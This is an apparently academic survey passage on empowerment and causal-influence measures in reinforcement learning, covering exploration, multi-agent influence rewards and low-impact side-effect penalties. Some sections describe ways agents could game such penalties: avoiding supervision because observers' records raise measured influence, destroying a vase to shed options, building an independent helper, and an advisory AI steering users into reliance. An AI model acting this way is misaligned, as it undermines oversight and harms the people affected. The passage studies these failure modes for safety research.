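Many later methods reward the information that the agent's own behaviour transmits, instead of the most it could transmit. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the first quantity effective empowerment and the second potential empowerment, which correspond to the factual and potential influence of Janzing and colleagues. It classes most skill-learning methods as using effective empowerment. In these methods, the agent draws a skill label at random, behaves accordingly, and earns a reward if a network can identify the label from the later states. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) likewise measures the information between a skill and a later state, and uses methods based on single actions mainly for comparison.

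Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combine effective empowerment with an estimate of what matters for the task. Their method has three parts:

- It estimates which parts of the state affect the reward, and creates extra training examples by swapping the other parts between recorded steps.
- It estimates how strongly each part of the action, such as the command to one joint, affects the reward.
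- It rewards the agent for H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s), giving more weight to the parts of the action that affect the reward.

Standard methods often include a reward for acting randomly, which is the entropy of the action given the current state. Subtracting the entropy that remains once the next state is also known limits the reward to randomness that affects the next state.

In simulation, their agent scored close to the maximum on 17 robot-arm tasks. It also learned to open a door using a robotic hand with up to 28 controlled joints, a task on which three other methods made no significant progress. Removing the influence term lowered the average score by 13% to 20% in three of eight tests of walking, running and similar movements, and by less than 3% in the other five. Each result comes from only four random seeds, and the method had not yet been applied to real robots.

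### Cards and a notebook

Effective empowerment reintroduces the problem of agents that respond to what they see. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) illustrates this with a robot and a card dealer. At each step, the dealer draws a random card and adds it to a stack on the table. The robot waves its left hand if the card is red and its right hand if it is black.

After three cards, someone who looks through the stack can work out every wave. A guessing network can too, so log₂ q is 0. Calculating the reward still requires subtracting the logarithm of the probability of the robot's actions, and that probability can be defined in two ways.

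The marginal version uses the probability of the whole sequence before the dealer has drawn any cards. Each of the eight possible sequences has probability 1/8, so the robot earns 3 bits, even though its waving didn't affect the cards. The causal version uses the probability of each action given everything the robot had seen by then. The robot's wave is certain once it has seen the card, so it earns nothing.

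The marginal version is therefore wrong as a measure of influence. The mutual information it measures is real but comes from a common cause, since the cards determine both the waves and the final stack. The robot with the dead button and the flickering lamp shared 9 bits with its surroundings for much the same reason. The error cannot arise if the robot chooses all its actions in advance, as in Mohamed and Rezende's method, because its actions then can't depend on the cards. For a robot that reacts, the causal version is also easier to compute, because it needs only the policy's own probabilities, while the marginal version needs an average over everything the robot might have seen.

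The notebook makes matters harder for both versions. Suppose the robot can write one of two symbols at each step, and the notebook remains open at the end. Belikov's formulas give the following rewards over three steps:

| Behaviour | Marginal version (bits) | Causal version (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Wave according to the card; the cards stay on the table | 3 | 0 |
| Wave according to the card; the dealer removes each card | 0 | −3 |
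| Copy each card into the notebook | 3 | 0 |
| Write random symbols in the notebook | 3 | 3 |

The causal version can be negative, so it is not a mutual information. In the second row, the robot loses a bit per card for responding to what it sees. In the third, it earns nothing for keeping an accurate record, even though the record exists only because the robot wrote it. The strict robot, whose action never varied within a state, also earned zero. Scribbling earns the most under the causal version, and it would earn more with a larger alphabet. Three random letters out of 26 would earn 14 bits.

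Scribbling does influence the notebook, so the causal version has measured correctly. What it measures is just not worth much to the robot.

### Controlling and finding out

Belikov expects the same problem outside the example. An agent that earns a reward for influence may find a switch with many settings and never leave it. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent's reward would solve this, and suggests changing the environment instead. If every action used energy, and the agent's movements became unreliable when its energy ran low, its influence would fall and it would have to leave the switch to recharge. Belikov proposes this as an experiment and gives no results.

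Information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the environment works, runs out as the agent learns. Suppose the lamp robot thinks the button is equally likely to work normally or be dead. Its first press provides 0.758 bits of information on average about which is true, but the total from all its presses cannot exceed 1 bit, the robot's initial uncertainty. CAI at a working button also happens to be 0.758 bits, but the robot earns it again at every step.

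Salge and colleagues accept this difference. They say the purpose of empowerment is to identify good states once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, not to guide exploration. An agent with high empowerment has no reason to look further, even if it knows little about the rest of the world. They see empowerment as a complement to curiosity and say it helps exploration only by keeping the agent away from places where it would get stuck.

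*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that an agent gains empowerment by learning an accurate causal model, and that an agent that gains empowerment must have learned something about causes. The claim is plausible for the control that an agent can actually exercise, but it does not follow from the formal definition, under which a robot beside a button has the same empowerment whether or not it has discovered what the button does.

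The few direct comparisons have mixed results. In experiments by Seitzer and colleagues, every version of CAI exploration learned faster than the information-gain method from *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016). A method that seeks situations where several learned models disagree came closer to matching CAI's learning speed.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, compared two intrinsic rewards, one for curiosity and one for influence, in small grid worlds. The curious agent received a reward for observations it found hard to compress, which are usually unfamiliar. For the influence reward, they trained two networks to predict the next observation, gave the action to only one of them, and used the difference between the networks' errors as the reward. The table shows how many million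 steps each agent took, on average over ten runs, to solve the task reliably.

| Task | No intrinsic reward | Curiosity | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Find a key and open a locked door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Find a key in a corridor and fetch a ball | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Curiosity was fastest in the first task and influence in the third. In the second, the differences were statistically significant only if one excluded a run in which two of the agents failed. Massari and colleagues call the results preliminary, partly because their reward relates to empowerment only under several assumptions.

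An agent can even explore well with a reward of the opposite sign. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward an agent when its current state and action reveal little about where it will be later. Their agents covered more of several mazes and other simulated worlds than agents using earlier methods. Wide coverage and control are evidently different goals, and which one helps more depends on the task.

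In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that an agent can maximize empowerment without choosing the most informative option. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play leaves the display on, and the display responds to the agent's buttons with digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

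To compare the two, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the records from one policy could be used to imitate the records from the other, whichever world is the real one. An agent that inspected can imitate one that played, because it knows the display's rule and can make up the digits and colours itself. An agent that played cannot imitate one that inspected, because it has heard only silence so far, which fits both an alarm that will never ring and one that will ring later. It can only guess what the inspection would have shown, which gives an error of one half. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative.

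Rewarding empowerment favours play. The agent controls one bit of the display whenever the display is due to respond, and has no control at the moments reserved for the alarm. If it inspects with probability p, its average empowerment is (1 − p)/2 bits per step, which is highest when it never inspects. Viteri and colleagues show that two rewards for surprising observations also lead to play, as does a common reward for rarely seen observations over a long enough period. The display is varied and responsive, but there is nothing left to learn from it.

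The agent can find out about the alarm but can't change it. In Massari and colleagues' grid worlds, by contrast, the agent could operate the doors and keys it had to deal with, which may be why an influence reward sometimes helped there.

Information gain leads the agent to inspect if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If they count equally, every policy earns the same total of 2 bits in the long run, because even an agent that only listens eventually becomes almost certain. Viteri and colleagues prove that this tie cannot occur when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. Total information gain then increases with every strict improvement in exploration.

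They also construct a score that ranks policies correctly for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Their proofs cover the policies that maximize each reward, not how those policies are learned. An agent with an empowerment reward might try the inspection mode by chance while learning, and its designers could keep the answer.

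## Influence over other agents

The doors and keys in those grid worlds respond the same way every time, but another agent responds according to its own policy. Influence on that agent's action has to flow through its sensors and policy (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*). A robot can shove a person aside as it would a cup, but to change what the person chooses to do, it has to change something the person notices.

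Suppose a porter in the next room can see the lamp but not the robot, and comes in whenever the lamp flips. If the robot stands at the button and presses half of the time, its influence on the porter's action is 0.758 bits, the same as its influence on the lamp. If the porter responds to only half of the flips, the figure falls to 0.273 bits, and if the porter is asleep it is zero. It can never exceed the robot's influence on the lamp, because nothing else connects the two. (The figures for the porter are calculations on the invented example.)

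The porter can also influence the robot, such as by knocking on the wall to ask for light. The mutual information between their actions would then include influence in both directions. A porter who learns that the lamp means nothing will stop looking at it, and the robot will lose its influence even though the button and the lamp still work.

### A reward for changing what others do

The best-known reward for this kind of influence comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare what another agent is likely to do, given the action the first agent took, with what it would be likely to do on average over the actions the first agent might have taken. For agent k, the reward is

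c_k = Σⱼ D( P(Aⱼ | a_k, sⱼ) ‖ Σ_b P(b | sⱼ) P(Aⱼ | b, sⱼ) ),

where the outer sum covers the other agents, sⱼ is what agent j observes, and b stands for each action that agent k could have taken. Agent k then learns from a weighted sum of c_k and its ordinary reward.

As with CMI, the average of these divergences is a mutual information. For one other agent in a situation s, averaging over agent k's actions gives

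Σₐ P(a | s) D( P(Aⱼ | a, s) ‖ P(Aⱼ | s) ) = I(A_k; Aⱼ | s).

This is the CAI formula with another agent's action instead of an object's next state, and agent k's own policy instead of a uniform distribution over actions.

Because the reward is computed from the agent's own policy, it again depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the robot presses nine times in ten, it gets a reward of 0.04 bits for a press and 2.40 bits for a wait. If it always presses, it gets nothing. Van der Heiden and colleagues object that an agent that has found a good strategy may have to keep varying its actions to get this reward. They instead use transfer empowerment, a channel capacity that measures how much the other agent would react if the first one varied its actions. They also give the reward to the agent that reacts, so that it learns to watch its partners instead of memorizing their habits.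 In three simulated tasks, their agents learned faster and succeeded more often.

Jaques and colleagues avoid mistaking a common cause for influence by holding fixed what agent j sees and remembers. To keep the direction of influence clear, their first version divides the agents into influencers, who act first in each time step, and others, who see those actions before choosing their own. Later versions measure how a message or action in one step affects behaviour in the next, so every agent can influence every other.

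### Apples, a river and a signal

The experiments tested the reward on two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so greedy picking destroys the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short term by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others.

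The comparison agents used a standard learning algorithm, A3C, without an influence reward. A second comparison group could also see the other agents' actions, to check whether this extra information explained the benefit. The information helped, but agents with the influence reward eventually scored significantly higher in both games. The table shows the final collective rewards. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalizes agents whose rewards differ too much from those of the group.

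| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C alone | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did better than A3C alone, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. However, inequity aversion requires agents to see each other's rewards, while the agents in the last row needed to see only each other's actions, from which each learned to predict what the others would do. All the scores come from the best settings found in a search. Jaques and colleagues also discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the reduced competition is enough to make the others do well.

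One influencer in Cleanup developed a kind of signal. It moved only when going after an apple, so agents with a different field of view could infer from its movement that an apple had appeared. When it stood still, an agent at the river could infer that none had grown yet.

In the version with messages, each agent sent a symbol that the others received at the next step. The influence reward applied only to the choice of symbols, and in Cleanup the messages worked best when that choice received no other reward. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Agents that responded more to messages also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 experimental conditions.

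Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent's actions may influence another agent in a non-cooperative way, but argue that influence through messages is safer. The listener learns only from its own task reward and can ignore any message, so it will respond only to messages that help it. They add that this may depend on the agents interacting repeatedly, since a liar loses its influence only if it meets the same listener again.

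The argument doesn't rule out threats. In both games, an agent that fires its beam loses 1 point, and an agent hit by the beam loses 50. If the sender reliably fired after sending a certain symbol unless the listener moved away from the apples, the listener would do better to move, and the sender would have influence. The listener would still be worse off than if nobody had threatened it. The correlations cannot show whether this happened, because an agent that gives in to a threat also earns more than one that ignores it and gets hit.

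### Influence on movement and influence on value

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, look past the other agent's choice to what happens to it, and then to what that is worth. Their first measure is the influence of agent 1 on agent 2's next state:

I(S₂′; S₁, A₁ | S₂, A₂)

The measure is how much better one can predict where agent 2 will be by knowing agent 1's state and action in addition to agent 2's own. Agent 1's state matters because agent 1 may be standing on a switch that holds a door open for agent 2.

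Their second measure, the value of interaction, compares the rewards that agent 2 can expect given what agent 1 is doing with those it could expect on average over what agent 1 might be doing. For the part that concerns movement, the two measures give agent 1 these rewards at each step:

- Information: log₂( P(s₂′ | s, a) / P(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) )
- Value: γ (1 − P(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / P(s₂′ | s, a)) V₂(s′)

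Here s and a are the joint state and action, V₂(s′) is the total reward agent 2 can expect from the new state, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose agent 1 is on the switch a quarter of the times that agent 2 tries the door. When agent 2 gets through, the first reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whatever is behind the door. Without the discount, the second reward is 750 if agent 2 can now expect a total reward of 1,000, and zero if it can expect none.

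Wang and colleagues tested both measures as rewards in mazes. In one maze, two agents had to help each other through a door by standing on switches. Both rewards led to a solution, but the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues did not within the 9,000 training updates, even with a curiosity bonus added. In another maze, a switch opened three doors, and only one of the rooms behind them was worth reaching. After 7,400 updates, the information reward was still similar for all three doors, while the value reward was highest for the right one, and agents trained with the value reward performed better. The value reward took longer to become useful because agent 2's expected rewards at first include a curiosity bonus, which raises the estimated value of every unfamiliar room. Where every interaction helped with the task, the information reward did better.

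For each state, *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) similarly defines two sets of agents: those that affect another agent's immediate reward and those that affect its next state. Delayed effects on reward occur through these effects on the next state.

### Influence in a particular situation

The information measure of Wang and colleagues is an average over situations under the agents' current policies. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt CAI instead. They reward agent i for

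I(Sⱼ′; Aᵢ | Sᵢ = sᵢ)

with uniformly random actions. In a task with five predators chasing prey, this worked significantly better than using the actions the agents had actually taken. Their formula fixes only agent i's own state, whereas CAI fixes the whole state. If agent i's state doesn't include its teammate's position, the measure mixes cases where the teammate is close with cases where it is out of reach.

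*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds the situation and the other agents' current actions fixed and replaces one agent's action with up to 64 alternatives. A learned model then predicts three steps ahead, with all agents reacting to the changed situation. The score is the average distance between the teammates' predicted states after the actual action and after the alternatives, so it is not in bits. Looking ahead lets the method detect an agent that steps aside now so that a teammate can catch the prey later.

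In simulated StarCraft battles, their agents won 86.0% of the time on average, compared with 78.1% for the method of Du and colleagues. On three of the maps, looking ahead ten steps instead of three lowered the win rate from 88.8% to 68.2%, below the 75.6% of agents with no influence reward. At ten steps, the model's errors obscured the differences between actions.

Yu and colleagues state that strong influence can reduce the team's reward, for example when one predator forces another off a good route. They therefore multiply the score by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team's prospects have just improved. In a predator-prey game, removing this factor lowered the final return from 57.6 to 47.3. But the whole team shares the same factor, so an agent that gets in the way can still earn a reward if its teammates are doing well then.

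### Empowerment when several agents act

Shah and colleagues ask what happens when each agent seeks control over its own future and others get in the way. The others' actions reach each agent's sensor too, and the calculation treats them as noise. If each agent senses a single number, the empowerment of agent n is

Eₙ = ½ log₂( 1 + gₙₙ²Pₙ / (N + Σₘ gₙₘ²Pₘ) ),

where gₙₘ is the strength of agent m's effect on agent n's sensor, Pₘ is the power agent m uses, N is the sensor's own noise, and the sum covers the other agents. With gₙₙ² = 4 and N = Pₙ = 1, an agent alone has 1.16 bits. A second agent with the same power and gₙₘ² = 1 reduces this to 0.79.

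An agent that can move in several directions does best to put its power into those where it has a strong effect and the other agents cause little disturbance. But its choice changes the disturbance the others face. The program therefore repeats the water-filling calculation for each agent in turn until none can gain by changing its distribution alone (a Nash equilibrium). The resulting distributions determine the probes used to measure empowerment. The agents then act to increase either their own empowerment (the egoistic policy) or another agent's (the altruistic policy).

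In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one swung upright, stayed there and held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, though each then usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When one agent was altruistic, the other got upright in many cases where it could not have alone.

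The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all ended up moving the same way, and each lost some control over its own direction. Egoistic agents formed two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where all the others served a single leader, the others aligned with each other and the leader moved against them.

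The designers did not program dominance or opposing streams, but they chose to have each agent sense its own angle. Shah and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier model whose agents tried to keep many different views of their neighbours possible. Those agents drew together and aligned. The results therefore do not show that agents seeking empowerment will generally split into opposing groups.

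### Four ways to earn the same bits

The strong pendulum obstructed the weak one, and the altruistic one helped its partner. A measure of influence on the other agent can fail to distinguish obstruction from help. Suppose the robot acts or waits with equal probability. If it acts, it has a 0.9 probability of changing what the porter does, and otherwise nothing changes. The payoffs are again invented.

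| What the robot does | What the porter does as a result | Porter's payoff if the robot waits | Payoff if the action works | Influence (bits) | Average effect of acting on the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps: unlocks the storeroom | Goes in instead of waiting outside | 0 | 10 | 0.758 | +9 |
| Informs: signals that the lift is working | Takes the lift instead of the stairs | 6 | 10 | 0.758 | +3.6 |
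| Threatens: signals that it will lock the porter in | Leaves instead of finishing work | 10 | 4 | 0.758 | −5.4 |
| Obstructs: blocks the storeroom door | Waits outside instead of going in | 10 | 0 | 0.758 | −9 |

An agent can change what a porter can do, by unlocking or blocking a door, or what the porter expects to happen, by giving information or making a threat. Either kind of influence can help or harm the porter, so knowing which kind was used only partly helps to tell benefit from harm. A threat can work without the porter making a mistake. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes coercion from manipulation because coercion leaves the victim's ability to decide intact. A coerced victim rationally picks the only acceptable option left.

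The last column does separate the cases, but filling it in requires knowing what the porter wants. Wang and colleagues could assume this knowledge because their agents shared the task's reward. Jaques and colleagues wanted a method that works without access to other agents' rewards, so their measure cannot distinguish a benefit from a harm.

They also ran a small test in which one agent could either collect apples or release another from a box. An agent without the influence reward never opened the box, while one with it opened the box in 88% of runs. However, releasing the other agent was the only way to have a large effect on it. If the other agent had started outside the box, shutting it in could have changed its behaviour just as much.

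Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, programmed a game adversary to increase its own empowerment, reduce the player's, and keep some potential influence over what the player senses. The adversary pushed the player into lava and blocked the way back. When they gave it the ability to heal, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then healed the player enough to prevent death but not to allow escape, because it could continue to affect a living player. In earlier work, they had produced a helpful companion by having it increase the player's empowerment instead.

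## Penalizing influence to limit side effects

The game adversary harmed the player because its programmers had told it to, but agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. The reward depends only on where the box ends up, so if knocking over the vase saves even a little time, the robot will probably do it. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not require.

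A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalize the robot for breaking it. But the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and no list will cover everything. Amodei and colleagues would therefore like a general penalty for side effects. They expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the environment may already reflect what people want. They also expect side effects to be more alike than tasks are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture.

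### The empowerment penalty

One of their suggestions is to penalize influence itself, including influence the agent never uses. They would prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no intention of using the water there. Empowerment measures this kind of potential, so the robot's reward in state s would become

r(s) = r_task(s) − λ E(s),

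where λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and one with the key has more, because it can soon affect the world outside. An agent with this penalty would leave the key alone unless its task made the key worth the cost.

The channel would have to run from the agent's actions to the full state of the world, rather than to the agent's own sensors. Otherwise a robot could reduce its penalty to zero by covering its camera.

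Amodei and colleagues themselves say that the idea would not quite work as written. They give three reasons, and numerical examples support each one.

Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, not how much of the world changes. Suppose an agent's only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. It has at most one bit of empowerment, the same as an agent with a light switch. An agent with a separate switch for each of 20 garden lamps can produce any of 2²⁰ patterns of light, so it has 20 bits and would receive 20 times the penalty of the agent with the power button.

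Another objection is that an agent has maximum empowerment whenever a bystander writes down everything it does, even though a few notes hardly matter. If someone writes down whether the lamp robot presses or waits, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment even far from the button. Standing at the button with nobody watching, it has 0.763 bits. (The figures for the lamp and the other invented cases in this section are calculations, not published results.) The robot would therefore be penalized less for standing at the button unobserved than for standing far from it while someone takes notes. Since supervision usually involves keeping records, an agent with this penalty might learn to avoid supervision.

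An agent penalized for its empowerment may break a vase in order to lose the option of breaking it. Suppose a robot spends 20 steps beside a vase and can smash it or leave it alone at each step. While the vase is whole, the robot's one-step empowerment is 1 bit, so a robot that never smashes the vase is penalized for 20 bits in total. A robot that smashes it at the first step is penalized for only 1 bit, because from then on both actions lead to the same broken vase.

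*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) adds the objection that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the actions. If "go to the button and press it" is a single action, the lamp robot has 0.763 bits of one-step empowerment from anywhere in the room. If the robot moves one pace at a time, it has none until it reaches the button.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly criticizes empowerment as discontinuously sensitive to the arbitrary choice of horizon. If the button is five paces away, the robot's empowerment over the lamp is zero with a horizon of five steps and 0.763 bits with a horizon of six.

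An agent might also get around the penalty by building another agent. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews earlier work showing that this can defeat penalties on increases in an agent's own abilities. The second agent must not be under the first one's control when it starts to act, or its actions would count as the first one's. For example, a cleaning robot could build an independent helper to carry the bucket, and the robot's empowerment would not reflect what the helper could do with the water.

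### Counting the houses one by one

CMI can be calculated separately for each entity, so it might escape some of these objections. The penalty would be the sum of the agent's CAI over all entities:

penalty(s) = Σⱼ C^j(s)

Du and colleagues have already added up an agent's causal influence on each of its teammates, but they gave the agent the total as a reward rather than a penalty.

The sum does distinguish the power button from a light switch. If the agent is equally likely to press the button or not, each of the million houses carries 1 bit of information about that choice, so the sum is a million bits. The houses taken together carry only 1 bit, because they all carry the same one. The sum reflects the extent of the damage because it counts that bit once for each house.

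But the total now depends on how the designer divides the world into entities. The same button scores 1 bit if the designer lists the power grid as a single entity, and ten million if the designer lists ten light bulbs in each house. A high-definition television has about two million pixels, so if each pixel and each house is an entity, turning on the television gets a larger penalty than blacking out a million houses. Amodei and colleagues raise a similar problem for penalties based on the distance between states. A spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing, depending on how it is described.

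The designer could weight each entity, giving a house a large weight and a pixel almost none. This would produce sensible totals, but only because the designer had listed everything in the environment and decided how much each thing mattered, which a general penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

The sum can also miss an influence entirely. For example, a robot's action might determine whether two traffic lights at a crossroads, one for each road, show the same colour or different colours. Each light is red or green at random and is green half of the time whatever the robot does, so the robot's CAI is zero for each. But when the robot makes the colours match, both lights are green half of the time and cars collide. Treating the pair as one entity gives the correct value of 1 bit, though the designer would have to know in advance that the combination matters.

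The bystander's notebook is less of a problem for the sum. It contributes 1 bit, which is negligible compared with a million houses, and the designer can leave it out. However, if the penalty applies at every step, a bystander who records a million actions adds as much to the agent's total penalty as one step beside the power button.

If the penalty is a sum of separate values for each entity, the designer can also exempt those that the agent has to influence. For example, a robot has to influence the box it is supposed to move, and a penalty on all empowerment would discourage this.

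The same vase objection applies here. A robot's CAI for a vase beside it is 1 bit if the vase is intact and 0 bits if it is broken. Smashing the vase therefore reduces the sum, just as it reduces empowerment.

Penalizing losses of influence instead would discourage the agent from breaking the vase, but *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) finds that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) repeats this point. Suppose an agent takes some sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase on the belt in its place, and the vase is destroyed. The agent has lost some options involving the vase but gained some involving the sushi, so its empowerment may not change, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can bring about and not on which ones.

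Keeping the values separate would help here, because the loss for the vase and the gain for the sushi cancel only if someone adds them. A penalty on the size of each change would catch the swap, but it would need a rule for which changes to attribute to the agent, since vases sometimes break for other reasons.

### Why waiting can cost more than pressing

A penalty on CAI would penalize the lamp robot by 0.758 bits for every step it spent beside the button, whatever it did there. Amodei and colleagues wanted this kind of penalty for the bucket of water, but it gives a robot that has to work near the button no direct reason to leave the button alone.

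An alternative is to penalize each action by its own term in the average. Because each term compares one action with the average of them all, waiting has the larger term, 0.862 bits against 0.654 for pressing. A robot that minimized these terms would press the button only to lower its penalty by 0.208 bits. A designer concerned about side effects wants to compare pressing with doing nothing, so waiting should carry no penalty.

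Penalizing the CMI under the robot's own policy is no better, because a robot can reduce it to zero by becoming predictable. A robot that always presses the button or always cuts the power incurs no penalty.

Comparing each action directly with waiting solves this problem if the comparison uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0.9 for pressing, since the lamp flips with probability 0.9 after a press and never after a wait, and zero for waiting. The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't work here because it is infinite for pressing.

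The table shows how large each penalty on the robot would be for one step beside the button. The last column is a difference in probability, not a number of bits.

| Robot's behaviour | CMI under its own policy | CAI of the situation | Average action-level term | Average distance from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0 | 0.758 | 0.862 | 0 |
| Always presses | 0 | 0.758 | 0.654 | 0.9 |
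| Tosses a fair coin | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.45 |

Only the last column ranks the three robots correctly. Turner and colleagues also compare each action with doing nothing, but they measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

However, total variation also has an upper limit of 1, so cutting the power to a million houses still counts about the same as switching off one lamp. Comparing an action with waiting corrects which action the agent is penalized for, but not the size of the penalty.

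Comparing one step at a time can also miss influence that builds up slowly. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice, and measures its influence as the total variation distance between the distributions of what happens with and without it. If a person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time, the advice can shift what happens in one step by at most ε. But ε grows as the person comes to rely on the AI. Someone who starts by checking an AI's driving directions may be unable to find the way alone a year later.

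A message can increase this reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Its distance from the default is zero, so no limit on the effect of individual messages would rule it out. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser that maximizes its reward never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. Oberman proves that a cap on ε, imposed from outside, limits how much people lose of what they could have secured for themselves. The cap does not restore what they have already lost through the adviser's steering.

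### How informative is it that the AI was switched on?

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with an AI to the same world without it, instead of comparing the AI's actions with each other. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is its task, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. They want u to have an upper limit that is easy to approach, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain on its task.

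The AI switches on when a signal arrives through a wire, which passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal and leaving the AI off. X is the event that the signal arrives. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to define R, one of which measures how much X reveals about the future. Knowing that the AI was switched on tells you a great deal if it has taken over the world, but very little that you would care about if it has made a few paperclips and stopped.

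Mutual information looks like the natural measure, but it cannot work here. X is a yes-or-no fact, so for any description W of the future,

I(X; W) ≤ H(X) ≤ 1 bit.

Armstrong and Levinstein want the AI to be almost certain to switch on, which lowers the limit much further. If the gas blocks the signal one time in a thousand, H(X) is 0.011 bits. An AI reaches this limit as soon as anything in the future, such as one line in an electricity log, shows for certain whether it was on, so taking over the world cannot raise the figure further.

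The Kullback-Leibler divergence has the opposite defect. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that it is infinite however little the AI does, because a world in which the AI stayed off is impossible given that the AI was switched on.

Everything an AI does changes the future somehow, if only by moving some atoms, so the amount of information in X means little by itself. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore test whether X stands out from a large number of ordinary facts. Comparing the facts in bits would not help, since every yes-or-no fact has the same limit of one bit. Instead, they use a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds in its own way, and ask how much knowing X changes the expected scores.

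Suppose one of these functions counts the houses that have electricity. If X means that the AI has cut the power to a million houses, learning X lowers the expected score by a million. Learning that there was a storm last night might lower it by a few thousand, so X has a much larger effect. A line in an electricity log would not change the score at all.

Their formula for the penalty is

R = max over u′ and S of | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not X) |,

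where u′ is any of the utility functions and S is any selection of other facts. This is not quite the informal test, because the other facts now serve as background knowledge and not as competitors. They are still useful, as the lamp shows. Let u′ be 1 if the lamp is lit at the end and 0 otherwise, and suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off at the start. A robot that presses the button once leaves the expected score at 0.5, the same as if nobody had ever switched the robot on. But if one also knows that the lamp was lit at the start, the expected score is 1 without the robot and 0.1 with it. The facts in S reveal an influence that cancels out on average.

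This version handles all three objections to the empowerment penalty if the set includes suitable utility functions. A million dark houses count for more than one dark house, a bystander's notes count for little unless a utility function in the set depends on them, and breaking the vase makes the world less like the one without the AI. But the penalty is no longer measured in bits, and its size depends on the chosen utility functions and their scales. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting the AI, or another superintelligence, choose a set that probably includes whatever people might value, but an AI that could do this reliably would already understand human values fairly well.

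Naiff and Goel restate the test for single actions by comparing an action with doing nothing. They also repeat an example of how an impact measure can go wrong if it doesn't account for what people care about. In the example, an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably alter the planets' orbits in a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison.

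Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals avoids utility functions by describing the world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They then take the largest difference X makes to the probability of any complete set of values. Taken literally, this formula can miss a large influence. Suppose there are 100 measurements, each of which would otherwise be as random as a coin toss, and the AI sets the values of 50 of them. Any particular set of 100 values remains extremely improbable, so the largest difference is less than one part in a quadrillion. Checking each measurement separately would show that 50 had gone from random to certain.

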